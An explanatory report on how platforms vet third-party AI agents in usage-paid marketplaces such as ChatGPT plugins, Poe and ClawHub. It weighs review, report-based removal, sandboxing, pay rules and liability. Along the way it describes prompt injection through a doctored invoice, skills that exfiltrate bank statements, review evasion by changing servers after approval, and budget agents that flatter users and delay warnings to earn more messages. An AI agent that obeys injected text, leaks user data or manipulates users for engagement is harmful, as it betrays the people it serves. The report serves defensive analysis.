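# Vetting third-party AI agents in marketplaces that pay creators by usage

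## What agent marketplaces offer and how they pay creators

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person. It can read documents, search the web, write files and act inside other services such as email. In the last few years, several companies have opened catalogues where outsiders can publish agents, much as phone makers let outside developers publish apps. The company that runs a catalogue is the platform, and it usually also supplies the model or assistant the agents run on. The person or firm that writes and publishes an agent is the creator. A marketplace agent is what the creator lists, which may be a complete agent or an add-on that changes what an existing agent does.

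Platforms have to decide which agents to list, because an agent that handles a family's bank statements can do damage if its creator is dishonest or careless. Vetting covers all the checks a platform makes on creators and listings, before and after publication. Some platforms also offer creators usage pay, which rises with messages, calls, time or users. This complicates vetting because it gives creators a reason to seek more use whether or not that use benefits anyone.

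### The parts of a marketplace agent

Suppose a bookkeeper builds a household-budget helper, each part of which has a counterpart in a real marketplace. The helper reads a family's bank statements and bills, sorts the spending and warns when a payment is due. Its core is a page of instructions in ordinary English on which categories to use, what tone to take and what to refuse. A reference file accompanies the instructions, such as a table of typical grocery costs by household size. The helper also has tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a calculator or a web search, and an outside connection to the user's email account, where the bills arrive. It may also include program code, such as a short script that turns a bank statement into a clean table.

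Products bundle these parts in different ways. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a creator has configured for one purpose. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* lists its possible parts as instructions, sample opening prompts, uploaded reference files, built-in capabilities such as image generation, and links to outside services. A skill is narrower. It is a package of written instructions, often with program code, that an agent loads to perform a particular task. The plugin, a newer unit in ChatGPT, can combine skills with connected apps and interactive screens that open inside ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*.

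The platform can inspect and restrain only what it can reach, so it matters where each part runs. The platform's model reads instructions and reference files on the platform's servers. A plugin makes outside connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model call functions on another program, the MCP server. A creator can host that server on ChatGPT Sites, an OpenAI hosting service, or on another machine on the internet. A plugin can also include a local MCP app, which runs on the user's computer.

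Poe, a chatbot platform owned by the question-and-answer company Quora, has a simpler division between prompt bots and server bots. Prompt bots add plain-text instructions to an existing model. Server bots run the creator's own code on a custom backend for every message, so the user's words reach the creator's server. In the sample code of Poe's *Bot Monetization API*, the bot measures the length of the user's query before it answers.

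The builder of a custom GPT officially has less access, since OpenAI does not let builders view individual conversations. But the GPT may send relevant parts of what the user types to any outside service it connects to, and OpenAI warns that it "does not audit or control how those services use or store your data." A builder who also runs the outside service can therefore receive parts of conversations that OpenAI does not let builders view.

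Skills for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, are at the far end of the range. Installing one copies the creator's files onto the user's disk, where no platform limits the skill's access to whatever the user has allowed the agent to use.

### The budget helper's route from writing to use

To list the helper in ChatGPT's plugin directory, the bookkeeper would first write a plugin, or use OpenAI's Plugin Creator to draft one from a description typed into a chat. Before the plugin goes to review, the bookkeeper must verify an identity, publish a privacy policy, upload the package and fix any problems found by automated checks. Under OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, the helper may not collect payment-card data or bank passwords, or transfer money. The bookkeeper must also label each MCP tool according to whether it only reads, whether its effects could be destructive, and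 whether it reaches the open internet. ChatGPT's safeguards use those labels, and OpenAI's automated review can flag a wrong one. Once OpenAI approves the plugin, the bookkeeper chooses when to publish it.

After that, the bookkeeper has to upload a new package to change the helper's skill, but not to change its MCP server. OpenAI picks up server changes automatically, and eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks. It is even harder for OpenAI to observe what the server does with a bank statement after receiving it. This is one opening for review evasion, which means getting approval for a listing that the platform would refuse if the reviewer saw what it later does.

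Automated checks also wrongly flag honest creators' listings as malicious. The usual measure of this error is precision, the share of flagged listings that really are malicious. If a scanner flagged 100 plugins and five were malicious, its precision would be 5 percent, and the creators of the other 95 would have reason to complain.

OpenAI controls which plugins are recommended. Users can browse categories such as Popular and New & Noteworthy, and ChatGPT also suggests plugins during conversations, so a person who complains about an overdraft might see the budget helper without looking for it. Once a plugin is installed, ChatGPT uses it automatically on relevant requests. OpenAI forbids creators from writing descriptions that steer the model toward their plugin and away from others. It gives some plugins an "OpenAI Verified" badge after reviewing their quality, reliability and usefulness,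 but it tells organizations that the badge does not replace their own privacy and security review.

While the helper runs, the user decides which accounts to connect, and the helper cannot reach content outside the permissions of that connection. ChatGPT may also ask for approval before taking an action. Containment means limits like these on what an agent can reach or do while it runs, whatever its instructions say. The creator still controls any reply from the creator's server. Anyone who can put text in front of the helper, including the sender of a bill, also has some control over those replies.

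That last possibility is called prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was only meant to read as material. This would happen to the budget helper if a dishonest seller hid a line in an emailed invoice telling software to mark the invoice as already checked, and the helper did so.

Data exfiltration means sending a user's information to someone the user did not mean to share it with. The budget helper would do this if it passed the family's bank statements to a data broker while adding up the groceries. A dishonest creator can build this behavior into an agent, and a prompt injection can cause it in an agent built in good faith.

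*Plugins*, an earlier version of OpenAI's rules, required creators to mark any action that sends data outside as a "write" action, so that ChatGPT could ask the user to confirm it. The current rules still count posting messages, sending emails and uploading files as write actions. This protection depends on the accuracy of the label, which the creator supplies and OpenAI checks.

### Which marketplaces pay by usage

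The bookkeeper could not go beyond this step on ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not let plugins sell digital services. Two of the marketplaces described here, Poe and MeshCore, pay creators by usage today. MeshCore is separate from OpenClaw, but OpenClaw users can reach it from their agents. Much of the evidence about harmful agents comes from other platforms, which pay creators nothing per message, so it is of limited use for understanding pay.

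On Poe the bookkeeper could set a price per message and earn it on every message the helper receives. Under this per-use pricing, the platform charges the user for each message or call and the creator receives a share. Creators can set a flat rate on Poe's website or set the amount in code. In code, the bot first authorizes a sum, which reserves it, and after answering it captures the actual cost, which charges the user. Poe counts in thousandths of a US cent and shows the user the equivalent in its own points. For a bank statement that could be long, the helper might reserve three cents, or 3,000 units, and then charge two because the statement was short. A creator who reserves too much will turn away users who are low on points, and one who reserves too little may not collect the full cost.

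The creator can base the price on the length of the input, the length of the answer or the computing involved, and can explain it to users on a rate card. If the price depends on the length of the answer, the creator can charge more by writing code that produces longer answers. Poe still describes the coded system as a beta and requires creators to enrol in revenue sharing before they use it.

Poe also pays creators for bringing in subscribers. Tech.co's *How to Make Money With Poe AI*, written when the per-message price was new, put the fee at up to $20 per subscriber. Creators can ask for custom terms if the standard program does not suit them, according to Poe's *Creator Monetization*. Poe also covers the model costs of bots that run on the models it offers, and its recommendation system brings them users for free. A creator with no capital or programming skill can therefore offer a priced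 bot to a large audience. This helps honest creators, but it also lets anyone publish fifty near-identical bots at little cost to see which one catches on.

OpenAI made the best-known promise to pay creators by usage. In November 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the coming GPT Store would give a portion of the company's revenue to people who build "the most useful and the most used GPTs," VentureBeat reported. By the time the store opened in January 2024, two months after OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, users had made more than 3 million of them. *Introducing the GPT Store* described human and automated review, a way for users to report GPTs, and a leaderboard of popular ones. OpenAI also said there that in the first quarter it would begin paying US builders "based on user engagement with their GPTs."

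OpenAI published no payment formula at the launch. VentureBeat's reporter asked whether a visit of a few seconds would count, and whether use by builders or their colleagues would. Any formula would need rules for these cases. The reporter thought the plan was closer to Spotify, which pays artists for streams by its own formula, than to Apple's App Store, where developers set their prices. If OpenAI had divided a fixed part of its revenue among builders by their share of all use, this would have been a pooled payout, in which one creator's gain reduces the other creators' shares. The question about builders using their own GPTs concerns fake usage, which is use that someone generates to collect money or rank, not use by people who want the agent.

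After the first quarter, participants in a forum thread, *What is the status with GPT store revenue share*, asked what had happened to the money, and one of them posted OpenAI's answer. The company was testing "GPT earnings based on usage" with a select group of US builders whose GPTs were popular. It was not accepting other builders and promised more details when the program ended. OpenAI's current help page on GPTs covers building, publishing and privacy but not earnings. There seem to be no public figures on what the pilot paid or how the builders responded.

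OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs on the free, Plus and Enterprise plans, as França (2026) reported in October in *Por que a OpenAI desistiu dos GPTs personalizados*. It had already stopped people with personal accounts from creating or publishing GPTs by August 18, when a forum user quoted the rule in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). On October 26, the company blocked new GPTs in most Enterprise workspaces. It scheduled the standard retirement for December 11, 2026, but some workspaces, including those under the US government's FedRAMP security program, have until February 11, 2027. Builders may be able to move their instructions and files into a plugin, but OpenAI warns in its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* that access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to the plugin that replaces it.

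OpenAI's plugin directory grew out of two earlier catalogues. The company began taking submissions for a directory of ChatGPT apps on December 17, 2025 (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). According to the software vendor Alpic, OpenAI built up a separate set of plugins for Codex, its coding agent, from March 2026 and later merged the two. At its developer conference on September 29, 2026, OpenAI added full apps that open inside ChatGPT and automatic recommendations in conversations. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, took these additions as a sign that OpenAI wants developers to build businesses on top of ChatGPT. CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) describes a similar aim and names Adobe among the firms that will be able to offer software there.

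The payment terms do not yet support that ambition. OpenAI lets plugins sell only physical goods, and buyers usually complete the purchase on the seller's own site. Plugins may not sell subscriptions, digital content or credits, steer users toward an upgrade, or carry advertisements. Users may sign in to accounts they already pay for elsewhere. A grocery chain can therefore earn money directly from a plugin, but the bookkeeper, who has only advice to sell, can use one just to serve existing clients.

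OpenAI treats the limits as temporary. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025) noted that the company was exploring other ways for developers to earn, and OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* still describes the company as working on "a wider range of commerce use cases." For now, OpenAI rewards developers with placement. It may give plugins with strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction a better position in the directory, or have ChatGPT suggest them unprompted. Placement is worth money to a firm with something to sell elsewhere, so there is still a motive to inflate a plugin's apparent popularity even though nobody pays by the message. Large companies have a separate Marketplace, a catalogue of approved partner software that they can buy with money already committed to OpenAI.

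ClawHub, by contrast, appears not to pay creators. It is the public registry of skills and plugins for OpenClaw. Hex's *ClawHub* compares it to npm, the registry from which programmers download shared JavaScript code, and Product Hunt's *ClawHub* reports more than 52,700 tools and 12 million downloads. Neither description mentions payments to creators.

Third parties have added payments to ClawHub, the open registry of OpenClaw skills. The add-on described in Open Skill Index's *Skills skill-pay* lets the creator of any OpenClaw skill charge users per call and withdraw the proceeds in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. MeshCore, which OpenClaw users can install as a skill, lets developers set their prices and keep 90 percent, and it requires confirmation before an agent calls a paid service. Both charge by use, but the money passes through parties that do not run the registry. The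 malicious skills that researchers have found on ClawHub are therefore evidence of what an open registry lets in, but only indirect evidence of how usage-based pay affects creators.

Two other marketplaces are not yet open to the public. One, for Grok Bots, which are always-on personal agents of the same family as OpenClaw, is still being tested, so it has no payment record to examine. The other is an App Store for AI agents that Apple has discussed internally, as Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported on December 6, 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *Apple Has Discussed an App Store for AI Agents, Bloomberg Reports*. In one version, downloading an iPhone app would also install that app's agent. Apple has announced nothing, and the report gave no timeline. AppleInsider's *Apple is still considering an App Store for AI agents* (2026) adds that the new store could sit alongside the existing one.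 If agents came bundled with apps, Apple might see no need to pay their creators separately, though that is a guess about a product that may never ship.

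## Five views on how to keep these marketplaces safe

A company that runs an agent marketplace can protect its users in five ways. It can check agents before listing them, take them down after complaints, limit what they can do while they run, change what it pays creators for, or rely on the law to make someone pay for the damage. Each approach has defenders who would fund it first. The household-budget helper is a fair test case for all five, because a dishonest creator, a careless one or a stranger with a doctored invoice could cause it to harm the family that installed it.

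### Review before listing and remove after

Apple and OpenAI both run their stores this way. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) gives two principles behind the App Store. Users should have "a secure, trusted place to discover apps," and developers should have a lively market in which to grow. OpenAI tells plugin developers that its ecosystem "is built on trust." The store operators' case runs roughly as follows:

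1. Users cannot inspect an agent for themselves. They install it because they trust the store, and honest creators depend on that trust too.
2. Reviewers who examine a listing before anyone can install it will recognize most of the harmful ones, provided that software does the sorting and people make the hard judgments.
3. An approved listing will mostly go on doing what the reviewer saw. The platform can catch the exceptions by checking again and expelling the creators responsible.
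4. Review can keep pace with the number of submissions.

Therefore a platform should list only what it has reviewed, and should keep checking what it lists.

AI coding tools have caused a surge in submissions that could overwhelm reviewers. Apple says its own AI now compares apps for similarity and flags suspicious changes in updates, leaving human reviewers free for difficult cases. A reviewed store can also reward quality with better placement, as OpenAI does.

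OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* currently asks the creator of a plugin with an MCP server to provide, for review, a test account filled with sample data, five prompts the plugin should handle, three it should decline, and a video of it at work. After publication, OpenAI scans the server daily. If a scan flags a change to a tool, ChatGPT keeps using the description OpenAI approved, and a new tool stays unavailable until OpenAI approves it.

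The weakest claim here is that an approved listing will go on doing what the reviewer saw. The creator picks the test prompts, so a dishonest bookkeeper would pick ones on which the helper behaves well. The daily scan results that OpenAI describes mostly concern each tool's name, description and labels, and a server can start misusing bank statements without any of these changing. Apple has had the same problem with phone apps. In 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 that had passed review as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then changed to defraud people. The record of what app store review has caught and missed is the best available test of the claim for apps. Whether review can recognize a harmful agent is a separate question, since an agent's behavior depends on much more than its code.

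### Publish freely and remove on report

The official MCP Registry, a public directory of MCP servers, describes its own moderation as "quite permissive." It removes illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. It leaves up servers that are buggy, that duplicate others or that have security vulnerabilities, and it tells those who use its data to assume "minimal-to-no moderation." This is partly a matter of means, since the registry is a community project with few moderators. But its maintainers also hold a principle, which is that the central list should stay open and stricter lists should grow up around it. With the early rules of ClawHub added in, the case is:

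1. A registry is worth most when anyone can contribute to it. Approval in advance would turn away honest people along with the crooks.
2. Small hurdles deter much of the abuse at little cost to honest people.
3. Judgments about quality and risk belong with those who know the users, such as a company that builds its own approved catalogue from the open one.
4. When a harmful listing does get in, someone will notice and report it, and the registry can pull it before it does much damage.

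Therefore a registry should accept listings by default and spend its effort on removal.

The requirements for publishing are modest. The MCP Registry makes publishers prove that they own the name they publish under. According to OpenClaw Lab, ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish a skill, and automatically hid a skill once more than three users had reported it. Four hostile users could therefore hide an honest skill until a moderator restored it, which may be why ClawHub threatened to ban people who abused the report button.

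ClawHub has since moved some way toward the reviewed stores. OpenClaw now has VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, scan every skill and rescan active ones daily. The registry automatically approves skills found benign and blocks downloads of those found malicious. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* still calls the registry "open to publishing," though subject to upload gates and moderators. OpenClaw keeps part of its old position in doubtful cases, leaving suspicious skills available with a warning "for transparency," whereas OpenAI will not let a creator submit a plugin until its required skill scans have succeeded.

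Removal on report works only if somebody notices the harm, so it is less useful when leaks are harder to see. A budget helper could copy a family's bank statements to a stranger while still sorting their groceries correctly, and the family would have nothing to report. Scanning can't be relied on to catch such agents either. OpenClaw concedes that a skill that uses ordinary language to direct an agent to do harm will not match any virus signature, and it calls its scanning "not a silver bullet."

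### Contain agents while they run

Many security researchers doubt that anyone can determine whether a skill is safe by reading its files. According to *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026), reading them cannot reliably show whether the agent will follow a given rule, which files it will touch, or whether a routine that looks harmless will cause harm in a particular setting. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared three scanners that ClawHub uses and noted that none fully observes what an agent does when it runs a skill.

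Honest labeling does not solve the problem either. As *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains, a skill can declare certain tools as pre-approved. A user might take that list for a limit. In at least one major agent it has the opposite effect, removing the confirmation prompt for the listed tools and leaving every other tool available. The skill gains no powers that the user's session lacked, but the session usually has plenty, and a skill that turns them against the user makes the agent what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate powers that someone else tricks into misusing them. From there the argument is short:

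1. What an agent does with a skill depends on the user's files, the agent's memory and whatever text it meets, so no reviewer can foresee all of it.
2. A creator's declaration cannot set the limits, even when it is accurate, because scripts and system commands can do more than the declaration covers.
3. Limits that the surrounding software enforces will hold whatever the agent's instructions say, including instructions that arrive by prompt injection.
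4. These limits can be tight enough to prevent serious harm and still leave the agent useful.

Therefore the platform should build the limits first and treat any listing as one that might turn hostile.

Two papers describe how such limits could work. *SkillGuard* (2026) borrows from Android, where an app must hold a permission before it can use, for example, the camera. Each skill declares the permissions it needs, and SkillGuard checks every requested action and refuses any that does not fit the permissions the skill holds and the context it is running in. The design goes back to principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, chiefly that a program should have no more power than its task requires. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends that platforms run every bundled script in a sealed-off environment (sandbox), with separate permissions for reading files,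 reaching the network and launching other programs.

Suppose the budget helper can read one folder of statements and write to one spreadsheet, but has no network access. If an invoice contains a hidden line telling it to send those statements elsewhere, it won't be able to. But the family would probably like a monthly summary by email. The helper would then need permission to send email, and could use the same permission to send a bank statement to the wrong address. The premise to doubt is therefore the last one, that tight limits leave the agent useful. The question for containment is how much damage it prevents once an agent has the access its job requires.

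There is also some disagreement about what follows from unforeseeable behavior. *Runtime Skill Audit* proposes a better kind of review, in which the tester runs the skill in isolation with the sort of files and memory that would bring out the suspected behavior. If that works well, reviewers can foresee more than the case for containment allows. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) also describes faults in the containing software, such as a permission check that fires after the action has taken effect and missing barriers between skills.

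### Change what creators earn money for

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, objected to OpenAI's plan to pay builders for engagement within days of the GPT Store's opening. In her column, which ran as Mint's *Beware* (2024), she wrote that this kind of incentive "has a history of unpleasant side effects" and compared the store to Facebook. Her June 2025 column, which TechCentral republished, spells out the mechanism more fully. That column is about advertising in chatbots, but the steps carry over, because advertising and engagement pay both bring in more money the longer people stay:

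1. People who build a product shape it toward whatever brings in revenue.
2. Social media companies earned money from attention, so they built feeds that kept people scrolling, and clickbait and outrage spread.
3. A chatbot has stronger ways to hold attention than a feed has. It can flatter, ask personal questions and cultivate emotional attachment, and its users confide in it about their health, relationships and work.
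4. Engagement pay gives outside creators the same reason to hold attention that advertising gave the social media companies.

A marketplace should change what it pays for before harm sets in. Olson thinks subscriptions are healthier because they push companies to make products useful. She also wants regulators to act on AI advertising before the business becomes entrenched.

Two budget helpers might charge the same price per message. One warns in its first reply that Friday's electricity bill will overdraw the account and suggests a fix. The other praises the user's discipline, asks how money worries have been affecting the household, and doesn't mention the bill until its sixth reply. The second earns six times as much for the same warning, and a reviewer who read only one of its messages would find nothing to object to.

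Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, defends per-message pay on grounds of cost. His case, put together from statements that Tech.co, BTW Media and VentureBeat reported, is also simple:

1. Every message costs money to answer, and some bots rely on expensive models or paid outside services.
2. A creator who bears those costs alone loses more money as the bot becomes more popular.
3. A price per message makes the creator's income rise with the cost.

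Therefore per-message pay allows a wider range of creators and model developers to stay in business.

D'Angelo's and Olson's arguments conflict less than they seem to. D'Angelo's is about recovering costs, and a creator who only breaks even on each message gains nothing from sending more. The temptation that worries Olson comes from earning more than a message costs. Because Poe already covers the model costs of a simple prompt bot, nearly everything its creator earns per message is profit. The cost argument is much stronger for a bot that depends on a paid outside service.

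A user who pays for each message has a reason to drop the slow budget helper. If creators are paid from a pool instead, the user sees no price and the creator still earns money from the extra messages. Olson's warning therefore applies more strongly to the scheme OpenAI promised in 2023 than to Poe's.

Olson's analogy, that outside creators paid by use will behave as social media companies did, is the part of the case that most needs evidence. People also return to an agent because it is good, and then usage pay rewards the right creators. Past cases where creators were paid by use give some indication, but the direct test is whether usage pay rewards manipulative agents. Withholding usage pay may not remove the temptation to manipulate users, either. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT Store Has Left Some Developers in the Lurch*, which summarizes a Wired report, reports that some builders left out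 of OpenAI's pilot put affiliate links or advertisements into their GPTs, and these also earn more when more people use the GPTs.

### Make someone answer for the harm

The remaining proposal leaves the choice of safeguards open and makes someone pay for failures. Its supporters believe people take more care when they have to pay for the damage, but they disagree about whether the creator or the platform should pay.

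Platforms have not argued at length for putting it on creators, but their rules tend that way. Besides verifying creators' identities and disclaiming control over outside services, OpenAI requires plugin creators to give users a support contact and to attest that they comply with its policies. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* directs anyone who finds a vulnerability in a skill to the publisher, because ClawHub "does not maintain or patch" other people's code. Put as an argument, that position is:

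1. The creator wrote the agent and knows what it does, including anything on a private server that the platform cannot see.
2. Whoever can prevent a harm most easily should pay when it happens.
3. Victims can identify the creator and recover their losses.
4. A platform that had to pay for every creator's mistakes would list only large, well-insured firms, and the bookkeeper would have nowhere to publish.

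Therefore the creator should be liable.

The rival position starts from the platform's power over the marketplace. After attackers placed malicious skills on ClawHub, the security researcher Paul McCarty said, as ClawSouls quotes him, that nobody gets to "leave a loaded ghost gun in a playground" and walk away from what follows. (A ghost gun is a firearm that the police cannot trace.) A fuller version would be:

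1. The platform decides what to list, what to rank highly and what to suggest in the middle of a conversation.
2. The platform profits from the marketplace, whether through fees, through subscriptions or because the agents make its main product more attractive.
3. Many creators are hard to find or have no money, so a victim with a claim only against the creator often recovers nothing.
4. A platform that expects to pay will find the cheapest effective mix of review, containment and pay rules by itself.

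Therefore the platform should be liable.

These two positions disagree about whether a victim can find a creator and collect damages, and creator liability works only if the victim can. Identity checks help on ChatGPT but would not help much on a registry where a week-old account was enough to publish. The case for platform liability is doubtful at its last step, because a platform facing lawsuits might pay for better checks, but it might also exclude small creators or disclose the risk only in terms that users click through. Whether the platform or the creator answers for harm depends partly on existing law and partly on how companies in similar positions have responded to it.

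### Combining the views, and where the next dollar goes

A marketplace can use all five approaches. OpenAI already reviews plugins, scans them after publication, asks users to confirm some actions and bars plugins from selling digital services. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* recommends review pipelines for marketplace operators and sandboxing for agent platforms. It also advises companies that install skills to keep an inventory of them and watch for changes. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* argues most plainly for checking both a skill and the software that runs it, because the two checks catch different failures and neither can replace the other. Koc and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the scanners used in review, since more than four-fifths of the flagged ClawHub skills were flagged by only one scanner.

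Some of these approaches make others easier. Reviewers need less time for a skill that cannot reach the network, and their findings about a skill's abilities can in turn help decide how to restrict it, as *Beyond Maliciousness* suggests. Lower usage pay would leave fewer near-identical bots waiting for review. But open publishing is hard to combine with full marketplace liability, because a community registry with a handful of moderators could hardly survive being liable for everything it lists. Anyone who wants open publishing will probably have to accept creator liability or none.

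The remaining disagreement is over priorities. If a marketplace had the budget for ten more staff, a store operator would hire reviewers, an open registry would hire people to answer reports, and a security researcher would hire engineers to build sandboxes. Olson's remedy needs few staff, but the platform would have to give up some growth in use. Supporters of liability would leave the hiring to whoever is held liable.

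The right choice depends partly on which harm is more common. Changing how creators are paid would do little to stop theft, because someone who publishes an agent to steal passwords does not care about the fee per message. ClawHub has attracted malicious skills without paying creators anything. Sandboxes do not stop an agent from flattering a lonely user into another hour of conversation, because the agent only needs permission to talk.

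The right safeguards also depend on where the agent runs. On OpenClaw, a sandbox on the user's own machine could restrict a skill's access to their files. Poe can't sandbox a server bot, which runs on its creator's machine, so it has to rely more on checking creators and on the threat of liability.

Each approach also implies something an observer could check. The table leaves out counts of removed listings because a marketplace that searches harder will find more to remove even as conditions improve. It uses outcomes that are harder to confuse with enforcement effort.

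| Approach | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Review before listing, remove after | After a marketplace adds screening, the share of malicious agents among new listings falls and stays down | The share recovers within months as dishonest creators adapt |
| Publish freely, remove on report | Users report most harmful listings before many people have installed them | Outside researchers, not users, find most of them, after thousands of installs |
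| Contain agents while they run | Where agents run under tight limits, users lose less data even when as many bad agents get listed | Most losses pass through permissions that the agent needed for its job |
| Change what creators earn money for | Under pooled payouts, manipulative agents gain share of use, and they lose it when the basis of pay changes | Their share is the same whether or not creators earn by use |
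| Make someone liable | Marketplaces tighten their checks when platforms become liable, and change little when only creators are | Platforms respond by rewriting their terms or dropping small creators, and harm to users does not fall |

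## What app store review has caught and missed

The store operators' case depends on approved listings mostly continuing to do what the reviewer saw, and phone apps provide the longest record for checking this. Apple and Google refuse millions of submissions a year, and evidence from users' phones suggests that Google's store is much safer than most other sources of Android apps. Harmful apps still get through, and some of the methods used to evade review work even better when a program runs on its developer's own server.

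### How a store checks an app

Google and Apple both start app review by asking who the developer is. In 2025 Apple rejected more than 138,000 developer enrollments. Identity checks make it harder for a banned developer to return, but a developer can spread the risk over several accounts. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, found one maker of phone-optimizing and mindfulness apps using at least six account names on Google Play. If Google closed one account, the apps under the other names could stay.

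Software then examines the app. Google's pre-review checks detect common faults, such as a broken link to the privacy policy, before the developer submits the app. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and last year it added its generative AI models to help human reviewers find malicious patterns faster. Excessive requests for data are relatively easy to catch because an Android app has to declare its permissions. In 2025, Google kept more than 255,000 apps from getting too much access to sensitive data.

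A store can also run the app on a test device and record what it does, and trials with real users can add to this. Google requires some developers to run such trials before publishing. Apple checks the early versions that developers give to testers through its TestFlight service, and in 2025 it blocked more than 2.5 million of them over fraud or security concerns. A test run shows only what the app does during that run, under the conditions the tester set up.

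Human reviewers handle the cases the software can't settle. Apple's review team evaluated 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or about 25,000 a day, so its reviewers can't have spent long on most of them.

After approval, a developer can release an update in stages, sending it to a small share of users before everyone else. This limits the damage from an honest mistake, such as a version that crashes, but does little to restrain a dishonest developer, who can choose not to use it.

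Once an app is listed, users can report a bad app through tools such as Apple's Report a Problem and warn each other in reviews. Dishonest developers undermine these warnings with fake ratings and reviews. Apple blocked close to 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews in 2025, and Google blocked 160 million.

Removing an app from a store stops new installs but does not necessarily delete the app from phones that already have it. Kotzias and colleagues traced 4.8 percent of unwanted installs to backups that people had used to copy their old apps onto a phone. Stores therefore also need a way to act on the device. Google Play Protect, the malware scanner built into Android, checks installed apps from any source and can warn the user or block the app. In 2025 it identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play.

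A platform that runs agents on its own servers can switch one off for every user at once. Remote disabling is harder on OpenClaw, where the creator's files are already on the user's disk.

### Why refusals do not measure what got through

Both companies published their 2025 totals in 2026. The earlier Google figures come from Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*.

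| | Google Play, 2023 | Google Play, 2024 | Google Play, 2025 | Apple, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 2.28 million apps | 2.36 million apps | 1.75 million apps | Over 2 million submissions |
| Developer accounts banned | 333,000 | 158,000 | Over 80,000 | 193,000 |

Google's refusals fell by about a quarter in a year, and its bans by about half. Google credits its defenses with discouraging dishonest developers from trying, which may be right, but the numbers would also fall if Google had become worse at spotting them. Suppose reviewers stop 90 of the 100 harmful apps submitted in one year, then stop 60 harmful apps the next year. If developers submitted 65 in the second year, reviewers missed five and did slightly better than before, but if developers submitted 100 again, reviewers missed 40.

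The totals also mix theft with much milder offenses. Apple refused more than 443,000 submissions for privacy violations, 371,000 as spam, copies or otherwise misleading, and 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. Even if no submission was counted twice, these groups make up less than half of the 2 million. Apple refused the rest under other guidelines, including those on quality.

Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for changing after approval. This figure is closer to a count of failures, since all of those apps had passed review. But it includes only the cases Apple found, so it would be lower if Apple had looked less.

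### What researchers found on people's phones

To estimate what gets past app store review, researchers have to look at phones instead of the review queue. Kotzias and colleagues used records from 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019, whose owners ran a security company's software and had agreed to share data. For many installs, the records showed which program had installed the app, so the researchers could trace it to Google Play, another store, a web browser or some other source.

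They counted an app file as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it. Unwanted apps included malware, such as programs that steal bank passwords, and lesser nuisances, such as apps that show excessive ads. They then calculated the share of installs from each source that were unwanted.

| Source | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of installs from this source |
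|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87% | 67% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Web downloads | Under 0.1% | Not given here | 3.8% |

An install from another store was about five times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. Amazon's and Vivo's stores were almost as safe as Google's, but users of some other leading stores were up to 19 times as likely to encounter an unwanted app. Some of this variation may reflect differences in who uses each store and what they are looking for.

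Google Play was still the largest source of unwanted apps because people got nearly all their apps there. An agent marketplace with a low rate of bad listings could likewise become the largest source of unwanted agents. At Google Play's rate, ten million installs would include 60,000 unwanted ones.

The true rates in 2019 were probably higher, because the researchers had VirusTotal results for only 13 percent of the app files and treated the rest as harmless. They could reliably identify the installing app for only 24 percent of installs, though they report that the comparison between sources held up when they included all installs. Their sample had few phones in China, where access to Google's store is restricted. Google's defenses have changed since then, so the ranking of sources is more useful today than the exact percentages.

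Google's *Android developer verification* reports a much larger gap, with over 90 times more malware found from sideloaded sources (those outside an official store) than on Google Play. The two figures measure different things. Google counted malware by its own analysis, while Kotzias and colleagues included nuisance software and calculated a rate per install. Both favor the reviewed store, but only the smaller estimate is independent, and Google has an interest in the size of the gap.

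### Three ways past a reviewer

Harmful listings that get through review tend to do so by changing after approval, behaving differently for reviewers than for users, or having a harmful part that the store doesn't review.

The 59,000 apps Apple removed had changed after approval. Apple recently removed Freecash for this tactic (iClarified, 2026). On Google Play, the security company ThreatFabric reported a case in July 2025 involving Anatsa, malware that takes over people's bank accounts. The developer published a working document reader, waited about six weeks while people installed it, and then added the malicious code in an update. The app had more than 50,000 downloads, and the harmful version spread for about a week in late June. A week is a quick response for this field, but it is long enough for accounts to be emptied.

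A browser extension is a small program that adds a function to a web browser, and many extensions can read every page the user visits. Browsers install extension updates automatically, so a user who chose a harmless extension can receive a harmful version years later without doing anything.

The Great Suspender put idle browser tabs to sleep to save memory, and more than 2 million people used it. Its original developer sold it in June 2020. In an update that October, the new owner added code that alarmed users who inspected it, and in February 2021 Google removed the extension and disabled it in people's browsers. Reviewers had not misjudged the original extension, which was harmless before the sale.

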